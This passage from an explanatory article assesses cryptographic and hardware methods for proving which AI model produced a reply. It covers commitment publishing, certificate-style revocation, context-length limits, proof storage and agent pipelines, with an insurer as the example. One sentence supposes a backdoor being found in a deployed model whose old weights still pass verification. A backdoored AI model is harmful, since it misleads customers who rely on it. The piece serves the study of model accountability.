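Proofs of training have been used even less. Meiklejohn and colleagues concluded in 2025 that no zero-knowledge system had scaled to large models with reasonable proof sizes and running times, and the later designs for the biggest runs remain proposals. The checks used so far cover narrower claims. Prime Intellect checked the machines that wrote training examples for INTELLECT-2, and Liu and Sharma's leaderboard accepts entries with a record of their training data. Participants in both chose to be checked,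 unlike a developer under investigation.

### What is missing from all of them

To verify a reply, a customer needs the commitment for the model that was supposed to produce it. For FlashProve to work, every lab would have to publish a commitment for each model it releases, and there seems to be no agreed place to do so. dcolley mentions that providers could publish commitments directly, or that a blockchain register or a shared model registry could hold them.

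One commitment per model wouldn't be enough, because a service that proved a million replies a day would use up a FlashProve commitment in roughly 16 days. The insurer can't compute the next one itself, so someone it trusts would have to confirm each time that the new commitment covers the same model.

A commitment also doesn't show whether the developer has withdrawn the weights. Suppose the developer of the insurer's model discovers a backdoor and releases a corrected version. The old commitment remains mathematically valid, so proofs made with the faulty weights would still pass. Chip makers publish lists of revoked certificates for this reason, but model developers don't seem to have a comparable practice. The insurer could ask its provider to check for withdrawals, though the provider may want to keep using the old weights.

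Most of the proof systems also can't handle the context lengths of the models that customers buy. Ten of the eleven Kimi K3 providers offer a context of a million tokens. Attestable and Sable are limited to about 16,000 tokens, less than 2% of that, and FlashProve is limited to 1,024, about 0.1%. Hardware attestation handles long prompts better, but it slows down when a model needs more than one server.

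Even where checks exist, customers need software to run them. The usual interface for requesting replies from a model has no standard field for a proof, so each system adds its own data or extra steps. An insurer with two providers might therefore need two verification programs. Customers also need storage, since FlashProve proofs for 10,000 letters would take up 190 gigabytes. Apple avoids most of these difficulties because it controls both the server and the device, unlike a company that buys from several suppliers.

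Agents make verification harder because one task can involve many replies. The insurer might have one model read a scanned letter, a search program fetch the policy, a second model draft the answer and a third review it. A proof for the draft covers the prompt, including whatever the search program returned, but doesn't show that the program found the right policy. The models may also come from different companies. OpenRouter can switch providers mid-conversation because it re-ranks them for every request that involves tools.

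If the agent made 20 model calls and waited for a FlashProve proof of each before acting, proving and checking would add about 26 minutes to the task. Most agents would reach the token limit well before then.
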